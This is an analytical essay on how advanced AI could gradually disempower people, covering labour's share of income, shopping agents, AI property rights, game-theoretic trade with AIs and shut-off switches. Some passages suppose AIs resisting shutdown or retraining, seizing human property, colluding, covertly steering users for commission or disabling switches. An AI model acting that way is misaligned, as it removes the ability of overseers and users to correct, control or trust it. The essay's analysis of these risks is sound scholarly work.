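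Markets have traded in human beings, and governments have committed genocide. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the worst regimes needed people to run them, which left people some influence and meant that a regime would eventually collapse if it failed to support basic needs. But a regime can fail very badly at this without collapsing. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people.

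Problems spread from one system to another through money and law. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying for laws that make it easier. Remedies can also move a problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy bread again, but they now rely for that income on a government that can fund itself without taxing them.

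Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Until now, beliefs and customs have needed people to pass them on, so any that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write about, recommend and discuss ideas could keep a harmful one in circulation after it had ruined its followers.

### Explicit and implicit steering

People steer an economy explicitly when they act to change it, by striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work for it. They steer it implicitly when others depend on them. An employer who wants skilled workers has to pay them, the workers spend their pay on things they want, and other companies make those things. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit steering matters more and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy without it.

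People's explicit attempts to steer a system often work only because the system depends on them. Suppose a strike costs a company $1 million a day, and the union's demands would cost it $30 million. After 30 days the company has lost as much as it would have paid by agreeing. If AI systems can do nine-tenths of the strikers' work, the strike costs only $100,000 a day, and the union has to hold out for 300 days to impose the same loss, even though the workers' legal right to strike hasn't changed.

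Governments depend on people too. Most governments live on taxes that people pay out of their earnings, and they need officials to apply the law and police to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, to show what happens when this dependence weakens. These states can ignore most citizens more easily because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

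The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. In Qatar about nine in ten residents are foreigners. The state relies on their labour but gives its most generous benefits to its own citizens, whose work it needs much less. Those citizens have little say in government, as the argument predicts, but they are not poor.

Being needed also doesn't protect people who can't refuse to work. In 1860 the American South relied on the labour of nearly four million enslaved people. The cotton market corrected its errors well, as merchants in Liverpool and New Orleans responded to each other's prices, but the people who picked the cotton had almost no way to leave, strike or vote. A government that needs people may also try to mould them. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments often expanded primary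 schooling after violent unrest to teach children to obey. So people's influence seems to come from being able to withhold something others need.

### Correcting errors towards a different target

Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy to look healthy while people lose influence over it. In an invented example, a region produces 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a day. Households spend $80,000 a day on it and AI data centres spend $20,000, so the price is $100 per MWh. Then the data centres start spending $120,000 a day.

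| | Supply | Price per MWh | Households' electricity | Households' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 MWh | $100 | 800 MWh | 80% |
| Data centres spend more, supply doubles | 2,000 MWh | $100 | 800 MWh | 40% |
| Data centres spend more, supply stays the same | 1,000 MWh | $200 | 400 MWh | 40% |

If power companies can double their output at the same cost, households get as much electricity as before but make up a smaller part of the market. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If nobody can produce more, households get half as much. If such losses go far enough, they lead to what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. This is most likely when supply is hard to increase, as with land.

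The market corrects errors equally well in all three cases. If a power station breaks down, the price rises and every buyer cuts back, as the users of tin did when the mine flooded. Allocative efficiency is at its maximum, because nobody gets electricity that another buyer would have paid more for. But a dollar counts the same whoever spends it, so the target has moved away from households. No measure of how well the market corrects errors would show this change.

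The example leaves out why the data centres want the electricity. If they use it to answer people's questions or design medicines that people will buy, the households are indirectly buying that electricity too. The target drifts away from human needs only if much of the spending serves very few people or nobody. Governments could cause this by competing to build ever larger military systems, even if no AI system had aims of its own. Companies run by AI might cause it by reinvesting their income in expansion indefinitely. The danger depends largely on how common such spending would become.

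### Exit and voice

People can help correct a system without understanding it if they can tell that it is harming them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of doing this. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys bread elsewhere or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change things by complaining, voting or protesting. Someone whose bread keeps going mouldy can signal the problem either way without knowing anything about baking, but the baker has to find the cause.

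Hirschman noticed that exit can be too strong. If every customer left after one bad morning, a bakery would close before the baker could respond. It is better if alert customers leave, which warns the baker, while less attentive ones stay, which gives the baker time to fix the problem.

Exit also fails if customers have nowhere better to go. Suppose three phone companies each have a million customers and equally bad service. Every year a tenth of each company's customers leave and divide evenly between the other two. Each company loses 100,000 customers and gains 100,000, so none of them sees a problem. In Nigeria, Hirschman found that the state railway's most demanding customers, who would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. With those customers gone and the government covering the railway's losses, its managers had little reason to improve it.

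The two can also reinforce each other. Hirschman later described this in East Germany, where the departure of tens of thousands of people through Hungary in the autumn of 1989 encouraged others to protest at home. On October 9 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. Armed police and troops were waiting, but local officials had no clear order from Berlin and held them back. A month later the Berlin Wall opened. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems in security forces would carry out an order to suppress a protest where people might hesitate, or would detect the protest early enough to prevent it.

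Exit and voice both depend on people noticing a harm and knowing its cause, which is difficult when the harm is slow. In the United States, cigarette smoking per adult peaked in 1963, but men's death rate from lung cancer did not peak until about 1990. Most smokers felt fine for decades, so researchers had to establish the link with statistics, as Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill did in 1950 by comparing patients in London hospitals.

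A product can also do harm far from its buyers. People who bought spray cans in the early 1970s could not notice the gas damaging the ozone layer. Chemists worked out the danger by calculation in 1974.

Companies can also disguise harm. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Researchers at West Virginia University tested some of the cars on the road and measured far more pollution than the official tests had shown. The company admitted the deception in 2015.

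Governments acted in all three cases, but only after a few specialists had worked out what was happening. Working this out requires understanding more than the signal but much less than the whole economy.

A gradual loss of influence would be hard to notice for similar reasons. It would take years, no single company would cause it, and rising incomes could hide it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that AI systems which favour whatever attracts attention will push governments towards visible crises and away from slow problems. Governments would then lose the experts who could challenge the systems' decisions. In Sahoo's simulations, governments pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from data about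 any government, so they are not much use as forecasts.

### What the pay figures measure

If people's influence depends partly on their work, the share of income that goes to workers is an obvious measure to watch. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of the American economy had stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total that everyone earns from production, in the third quarter of 2026. The annual share is on track to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

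The 60 percent and 49.6 percent figures for workers' share measure different things, so the gap between them is not a two-year fall. The lower figure covers only employees. A self-employed plumber earns money partly by working and partly by owning a van and tools, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that the plumber has no reason to record the two separately. Economists who calculate a labour share therefore have to estimate the part that comes from work and add it to employees' pay. Some also leave out sales taxes and similar charges, which go to neither workers nor owners.

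Suppose a country's total income is $100. Employees get $50, self-employed people earn $8, of which $5 is for their work, and the government collects $7 in taxes on sales and imports. Employees' pay is 50 percent of income. Adding the $5 for self-employed work gives a labour share of 55 percent, or 59 percent (55/93) if the taxes are excluded from total income.

The official labour share has fallen too. It covers nonfarm businesses, which make up about 75 percent of the economy according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share*. According to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), it was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and 53.7 percent in early 2026. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that the share stayed between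 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War, began to fall in 2001 and reached 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. On this measure, the stability that Kulveit and colleagues describe ended more than twenty years ago.

AI can't have started the decline in the labor share, which began in 2001. It could have added to the recent fall, but *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026) found that the share has responded to booms and slumps since the pandemic much as it did before. Shifts in activity between parts of the economy have also contributed a similar amount.

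Not all of the income that doesn't go to workers is profit. Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* calculates that 7 cents of every dollar goes to taxes on production and imports and 2.8 cents to corporate income tax. A new tariff raises the share that doesn't go to workers even if no owner gets richer. Workers' share can also shrink without their pay falling, since corporate profits have been growing much faster than pay.

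Consumer spending rose from about 61 percent of American output in 1960 to about 68 percent in recent years, even though labour's share of income fell. People also spend pensions, government benefits and income from things they own. So consumers as a whole have not lost influence as buyers, though some may have gained it at the expense of others.

### Agents that shop for people

Consumers may also start to use that weight better. Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, made this case in October in notes that Cowen (2026) posted in *The economics of agents*. Companies can put far more thought into selling than customers put into buying. An airline or hotel may offer insurance at the end of a booking for well above the normal price, because few people compare prices. A personal AI agent could compare them every time. Collison asks how markets would look if people always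 spent at least ten hours researching a purchase, and expects companies to gain more from improving their products.

In Hirschman's terms, agents could turn everyone into an alert customer. They could also notice some harms that people miss, for example by reading test results that no ordinary car buyer would look up. But Hirschman's bakery needed some inattentive customers. If millions of agents read the same bad review, it could lose all its customers in one morning. Collison leaves open whether agents will settle on the same products or help people find ones that suit their own tastes.

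Some people benefit from other people's inattention. Suppose a gym has 100 members who each pay $30 a month, and 40 of them never come. If those 40 members' agents cancel their memberships, the gym's income falls from $3,000 to $1,800. To collect $3,000 again, it would have to charge the remaining 60 members $50 each.

Collison's case assumes that agents will be on the consumer's side. An agent that earned a commission for recommending slightly worse products would covertly harm its user, who would no longer be doing the shopping that might have revealed the harm. Cowen adds that sellers' agents may collude, perhaps without the sellers intending it, and that the law would have difficulty stopping them because nobody can understand how the agents do it. Because collusion tends to break down, Cowen expects some prices to rise for a while and then drop suddenly.

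Even a loyal agent can only spend the money its user has. In the electricity example, careful shopping might help households find a cheaper supplier, but it wouldn't stop the data centres from outbidding them.

### Owners, voters and resistance

People who lost their wages could still buy things if they had other income, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live on government payments or income from capital. But owners don't receive all profits, at least not at once. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026) finds that most of the growth in corporate profits came from earnings that companies kept to reinvest. Between early 2015 and early 2026, dividends and interest payments grew by 52 percent, while the income of households and government grew by 72 percent. ITIF uses these figures to argue that shareholders are not taking the workers' share,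 but the retained earnings also mean that managers decide how to spend much of the new profit.

People would also keep their votes, whether or not they were useful to anyone. Most retired Americans do no paid work, yet about a third of federal spending goes to Social Security and Medicare, the pension and health programmes that mainly serve them. Politicians of both parties are reluctant to cut these programmes because older people vote. This is good evidence that people can steer a government without working. But workers pay much of the cost, and they accept it partly because they expect to retire themselves. There has not yet been a democracy in which most voters lived on public payments funded by a few AI companies.

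Sahoo objects that elections could continue while representatives merely approved what AI systems recommended. Voters could still remove the representatives, but they would need to know that a different choice had been possible.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual disempowerment by AI include only feedback loops that make the problem worse, and leave out how people would fight back. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers called Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, since the European Union, China and the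 United States have different institutions and are adopting AI at different speeds.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution as a last resort that AI surveillance could take away. Jedlička replies that they mention conflict only in passing and assume that the security forces would win. Neither side offers evidence on how well a government with advanced AI could suppress unrest.

Earlier resistance had mixed results. The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites and made breaking textile machines punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. The Swing rioters achieved more. Courts transported hundreds of them to Australia, but farmers were slow to bring back the threshing machines they had destroyed. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831, the year before Parliament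 extended the vote.

Jedlička cites the 2023 American film and television writers' strike as an example of resistance to AI. After 148 days the writers won an agreement that studios could neither require them to use AI nor count its output as a writer's work. The studios had no other source of scripts good enough to film. Such resistance is likely to work best early, while companies still need the people who resist.

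## Can property rights protect people in an AI economy?

People who can no longer strike may still own property. Someone who saves through a pension fund receives part of the profits of hundreds of companies without working for them or knowing what most of them make. If AI systems did all the work and people owned the companies, people could live on the profits in the same way. They wouldn't need to understand the economy, but they would depend on whoever ran it to keep paying them.

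### Who owns the iron ore

Scott Alexander's 2016 blog post *Ascended Economy?* describes how an economy could lose its connection with people. In his example, a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers need wages, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and its customers drive their children to football. The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program, and each change raises profits. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could build mines, factories and spacecraft for no one's benefit.

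In the simplest loop, one company buys steel and makes mining robots, and another buys the robots and makes the steel. Alexander thought such a loop could start only by accident, because people provide the money for the first companies and so remain the "stockholders of last resort". But if each company in a long chain slightly misjudges what the one before it wants, the hundredth may do something that no person wants.

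FEE's *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), by the economist Robert P. Murphy, replies that the two companies need iron ore. If people own the mines, the robots can't multiply unless an owner agrees to sell. Every company also has to earn more than it spends, so it has to offer something customers value.

In *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, Murphy (2016) answers a blog reader's objection that efficient robots could earn enough to buy the mines. Murphy compares robots to enslaved people in the United States in 1855, who could not have built their own economy unless their owners chose to free them. The comparison weakens Murphy's argument, because ten years later a war and a constitutional amendment freed enslaved people against most owners' wishes. Owning the mines protects people only while the law on who can own what stays the same.

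### Why an AI might respect other people's property

Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, would change that law. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that people would be safer if AIs could earn wages and own things:

1. People work and invest because they expect to keep what they earn.
2. If a strong group takes everything a weaker group owns, everyone else learns that they could be next, so they work and invest less.
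3. AIs that owned property would lose by this too.
4. Most AIs could expect to be the weaker group one day, because newer models would overtake them.
5. So AIs that owned property would have reason to protect everyone's, including that of people who no longer produced anything.

Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where property the federal government doesn't own is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would win a war over it. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. The Bolsheviks seized factories and crops without compensation between 1918 and 1921, and Russia's industrial output fell by about 80 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't explain the whole fall.

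In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Filan objected that AIs that still did useful work could agree to deny property rights only to those who did none. Assadi replied that even the useful AIs would expect to become obsolete, and so would not want a rule that let others take property from the obsolete. Even if the strongest AIs never expected to become obsolete, they might worry that the weaker ones would stop working for them.

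Assadi also thinks property rights would encourage companies to build AIs that share human aims, because a company would recover its costs only if its AIs chose to hand over some of their wages. Filan pointed out that a company able to train such AIs could presumably also train them to leave people alone, which would make the rights unnecessary. Assadi replied that the first AIs may be easy to train this way, but the values of later ones may drift.

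The argument depends on there being many AIs. A single AI that could do everything for itself would have no reason to care whether anyone trusted it with their property.

It also depends on gradual progress, since an AI that improved its own software fast enough could leave other AIs behind. Economists describe this possibility with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research on it doubles. Suppose that AIs do the research on a fixed number of computers. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes them four times as efficient. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but they do it four times as fast, so it takes half the time and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, they become only 41 percent more efficient, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Assadi considers it about as likely as not that *r* has recently been above 1 for AI. But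 recent progress has also relied on more computers and more data, so Assadi puts the chance that progress will accelerate this way at 5 to 10 percent. The underlying estimates are very noisy.

The last condition is that AIs can't coordinate perfectly. If they could make completely reliable agreements, they could take people's property and promise to leave one another's alone. Assadi thinks AIs will still have secrets and struggle to prove that they will keep a promise, since neural networks are hard to interpret even for other neural networks. Assadi notes that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach but doesn't take his stock. However, the police would stop Amazon if it tried. The simulated trading programs also learned to hold back together without communicating, so AIs may not need reliable promises to act as a group.

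### Tasmania and Georgia

Assadi's hardest case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland about 12,000 years ago. British colonists began to settle there in 1803. From the mid-1820s to 1832, fighting killed 600 to 900 Aboriginal people and more than 200 colonists. The colonial government then sent most of the Aboriginal survivors to Flinders Island, where about 130 of some 180 exiles had died by 1847. The colonists took the land, though descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in Tasmania.

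Assadi accepts that the colonists probably gained by this. He attributes the gain to an enormous gap in technology and to the two peoples never having shared a system of property. He also says the colonists had no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. Yet George Augustus Robinson, whom the colonial government employed to contact the surviving clans, persuaded many of them to leave their land. The clans could negotiate, but no court would have held the colonists to a bargain.

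The Cherokee shared a legal system with the people who took their land. They had treaties with the United States and a written constitution, and many had adopted commercial farming. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia gave the land to its white citizens by lottery anyway, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave.

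Assadi considers this policy irrational, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American offers and made later wars worse. That may be so, but the lottery winners had little reason to fear that the state would take their land next. White Georgians kept buying and selling land, because everyone knew whom the state had excluded. AIs could exclude people in the same way. Assadi thinks this is less likely if AIs and people have worked in the same organisations and under the same law for decades, and that denying AIs any rights would make the distinction between the two groups more obvious.

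Assadi told Filan that the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement might be 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These are personal guesses, and even the lower one is very high.

### Peace through trade

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue, but their reason is trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* begins with current law, under which a company owns its AI. If the AI's goals only partly match the company's, the company will want to shut it down or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so the AI has reason to resist, and the company has reason to strike first.

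They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Here is an example with invented payoffs, giving people's first and the AI's second:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down wouldn't prevent conflict between people and AIs, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more powerful. A single peace treaty wouldn't work either, since after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But a court could enforce small contracts, such as one in which people give an AI computing power in return for a new medicine. Each deal makes both sides slightly richer, and an attack would end all future deals.

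Suppose trade is worth 20 to each side if both keep the peace, so that peace is worth 23 to each. If *p* is the chance that the other side keeps the peace, keeping it is worth 23*p* and attacking is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*). Keeping the peace is better if *p* is above 1/19, or about 5 percent. If each side were certain the other would attack, both would still attack, but a little trust is now enough to prevent that.

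If trade is worth only 3 to the AI, however, *p* has to be above 50 percent. If trade is worth less than 2, the AI does better by attacking even if it is sure that people won't attack. So the argument depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people will have something to sell for longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. An AI that can earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines loses money by inspecting cables if a person will do it for $30. But if a robot could inspect them for $2 an hour, nobody would pay a person more than that. Assadi's argument avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that AIs want anything from people.

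### When taking is cheaper than trading

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994), an economics paper, models a similar choice on the American frontier, where white settlers and American Indians settled land disputes by fighting or negotiating. In the summary given by The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the choice depended on how much they would lose by fighting compared with negotiating, so better weapons on one side made violence more likely.

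Suppose land is worth $100 an acre to settlers and $40 to the tribe that lives on it. If taking it by force would cost the settlers $70 an acre, they will pay up to $70, and both sides can gain from a sale. If force would cost only $30, they won't pay more than $30, even if the law on sales is the same, and the tribe has to either sell for less than the land is worth to them or fight a war.

The history of treaties and battles between the United States and Native Americans fits this pattern. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, when settlers usually had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias. The United States established a standing army during the war with Mexico in the 1840s, which reduced the burden of fighting on settlers, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Many of the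 treaties also gave Native Americans poor terms. Wood (1992) concluded in *The elasticity of force* that the government had used its military strength to lower the prices it paid for Indian land. The number of treaties therefore overstates how well trade protected the weaker side.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to an AI that no government can punish. The AI cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they produce. It can steal all of it, which brings in *S* this year but only *s* in later years, because people stop producing much. Or it can take part of the zinc every year, like a tax, and get *T* each time. If δ is the value that the AI places on next year's zinc relative to this year's, it will choose the tax when

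δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, if *S* is 100 tonnes, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI will choose the tax if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. If there are rival AIs and people can move between their territories, the risk of losing people also limits how much each AI takes. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish, escape or persuade to wait.

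But this result relies on people doing the mining. If robots did it, the AI could seize the mine and the robots and still get 100 tonnes every year, so it would not settle for 40, however patient it was. People who lived only off what they owned could not threaten to produce less either, so they would depend on courts and police strong enough to punish the AI, or on other AIs with Assadi's reasons for defending property.

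### Losing ground within the law

Owners can also lose their position without anyone stealing from them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Beren (2024), compares people in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Landowners controlled politics and held most of the capital, which industry needed. Yet within 100 to 200 years they were a minor force, even in countries where the change was peaceful.

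In Britain, the landed aristocracy lost wealth through both falling prices and new laws. The price of wheat more than halved between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, partly because of cheap American grain, and rents fell with it. Parliament then used its legal powers to introduce a new tax on inherited estates in 1894, which it had raised to 40 percent for the largest by 1919. In 1911 it also ended the House of Lords' power to block budgets. Some of the same families are still very rich, so the aristocracy's decline is more a warning about losing power than about becoming poor.

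Beren thinks the landowners' main problem was that new kinds of capital grew faster than land, and that much of the growth went to new firms they didn't own. Buying a share of everything wouldn't have been easy, because many of those firms needed little outside money. It is still hard today. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a sultan can invest directly in a private AI company, but ordinary Americans can't do so through their pension accounts.

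Landlords also collected less rent when they didn't know what a tenant could earn from their land. Suppose a field yields £100 a year and a tenant needs £60 to live on. A landlord who knows both figures can charge nearly £40. If a factory on the same field makes £1,000, a landlord who knows only farming may ask for £80 and think it a good rent, and the factory owner keeps the rest. Beren expects people to be in the same position if they can't tell what AI systems will earn with the capital people lend or rent to them. So people can own an economy they don't understand, but they may collect less and less of what it produces.

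Small differences in growth rates add up. Suppose that people own $99 trillion and AIs own $1 trillion, and that all wealth earns 10 percent a year. AIs reinvest all their earnings. People spend half of theirs and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 5 percent a year.

| Years | People's wealth ($ trillion) | AIs' wealth ($ trillion) | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
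| 50 | 1,135 | 117 | 91% |
| 100 | 13,019 | 13,781 | 49% |
| 150 | 149,000 | 1,618,000 | 8% |

After a century, people are more than 130 times as rich as at the start but own less than half of everything. If 1 percent of their wealth passed to AIs each year through bad bargains like the landlord's, their share would halve every 69 years even if they spent nothing.

In the table, everyone earns the same return, but shares of wealth still change because people spend some of their returns, which they have to do if they live on them. Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, discusses an argument for the opposite result, that shares will never change because everyone will have equally good AI advice on investing and so will earn the same return.

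Beren expects that almost everyone might live far better than people do now, even as the human share of wealth shrinks towards zero. But AIs with 92 percent of the wealth could outbid people for land, as the data centres outbid households for electricity. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe a less hopeful "dual" economy, in which AIs respect human property but capture the growth for themselves, and human-owned businesses become a vanishing share of the economy. They warn that the human and AI economies may come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and that AIs might then stop respecting human property.

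Assadi also expects AIs to own most property eventually, but he thinks that gives people no reason to fight them. Beren would prevent AIs from owning most property by banning those that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people. Letting AIs own property gives them a stake in property law, but they may come to own nearly everything.

### From basic income to shut-off switches

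If people's security depends on owning capital, those who have none need to get some. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over the machines that would produce most income. They assume a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI and robots that can do people's jobs.

| Scheme, from least control to most | What people have |
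|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots |
| Basic income | Regular cash from the government, and a vote on who governs |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Payments from shares that the government owns and votes |
| Basic capital | Their own shares, with dividends and perhaps votes |
| Basic capital with shut-off switches | Machines of their own that they can direct, stop or even destroy |

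Trammell and Ho don't claim that more control is always better. Payments to people who do no work could last, like the pensions of retired Americans, because a taxpayer who cheats faces a legal system that the other taxpayers fund. But the arrangement relies on every powerful group expecting the others to keep to it, and one shock could change that expectation.

A government can easily cut a payment to its residents, as Alaska did in 2016. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend. To save money during a budget crisis, the governor cut that year's dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled the cut lawful. Residents knew exactly how much they had lost and could still vote, but they had no right to the money.

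Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed basic income also becomes irrelevant as the economy grows. A payment of $20,000 is a quarter of an average income of $80,000. After 20 years of 10 percent annual growth, the average income is about $538,000 and the payment is less than 4 percent of it. A government could link the payment to the growth of capital, but the owners of capital would have reason to lobby against that. Shares rise with the economy automatically. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate the shares they receive, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

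People with a basic income could instead buy shares for themselves. Trammell and Ho give reasons why a government might not leave this to them. Some people would save too little or invest badly. Spreading ownership also benefits more than the person who saves, because it protects everyone from a few owners who could use armies of machines to dominate the rest. And a large fund can buy into private companies and use its votes more effectively than millions of small investors could.

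A shut-off switch is meant to restore something like the power to strike, since its owner could stop some of the machines. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that building ways to destroy important infrastructure would be very dangerous if done badly. They include it mainly to show how far control could go. One owner's switch would do little harm to anyone else, so owners would have to act together, as strikers do. The switches would also have to keep working even if the AI systems running the machines had reason to disable them.

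### What an owner still has to know

Even a legal right to control a company may mean little in practice. Beren argues that managers already have far more control than shareholders because they know the business and care more about it. Someone who owns $10,000 of shares in a company worth $1 trillion would gain one cent by preventing the managers from wasting $1 million. Shareholders can sometimes stop the worst abuses, but they rarely try to do more. Beren expects that if the managers were AI systems, working faster than people and in industries that people didn't understand, owners might lose control in practice long before they lost it legally.

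Different rights require owners to understand different things. Someone who depends on a dividend needs to know how much the company owes them and whether it has paid. To vote well on who should run the company, shareholders need accounts that show how it is doing. The right to switch off a machine is useful only to someone who can recognise when it is working against them, though a missed payment might be enough to alert them. None of this requires anyone to know how the machines work or how the economy fits together, so ownership can take the place of that knowledge.

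Owning shares in a company can't replace a court that can make the company pay, or records that someone independent can check. Wirecard's auditor could at least ask the banks about the missing money, and people there could answer. If AI systems ran the company, the auditor and the banks, and kept accounts that no person could follow, the owners might not learn that the profits were false until the dividends stopped.
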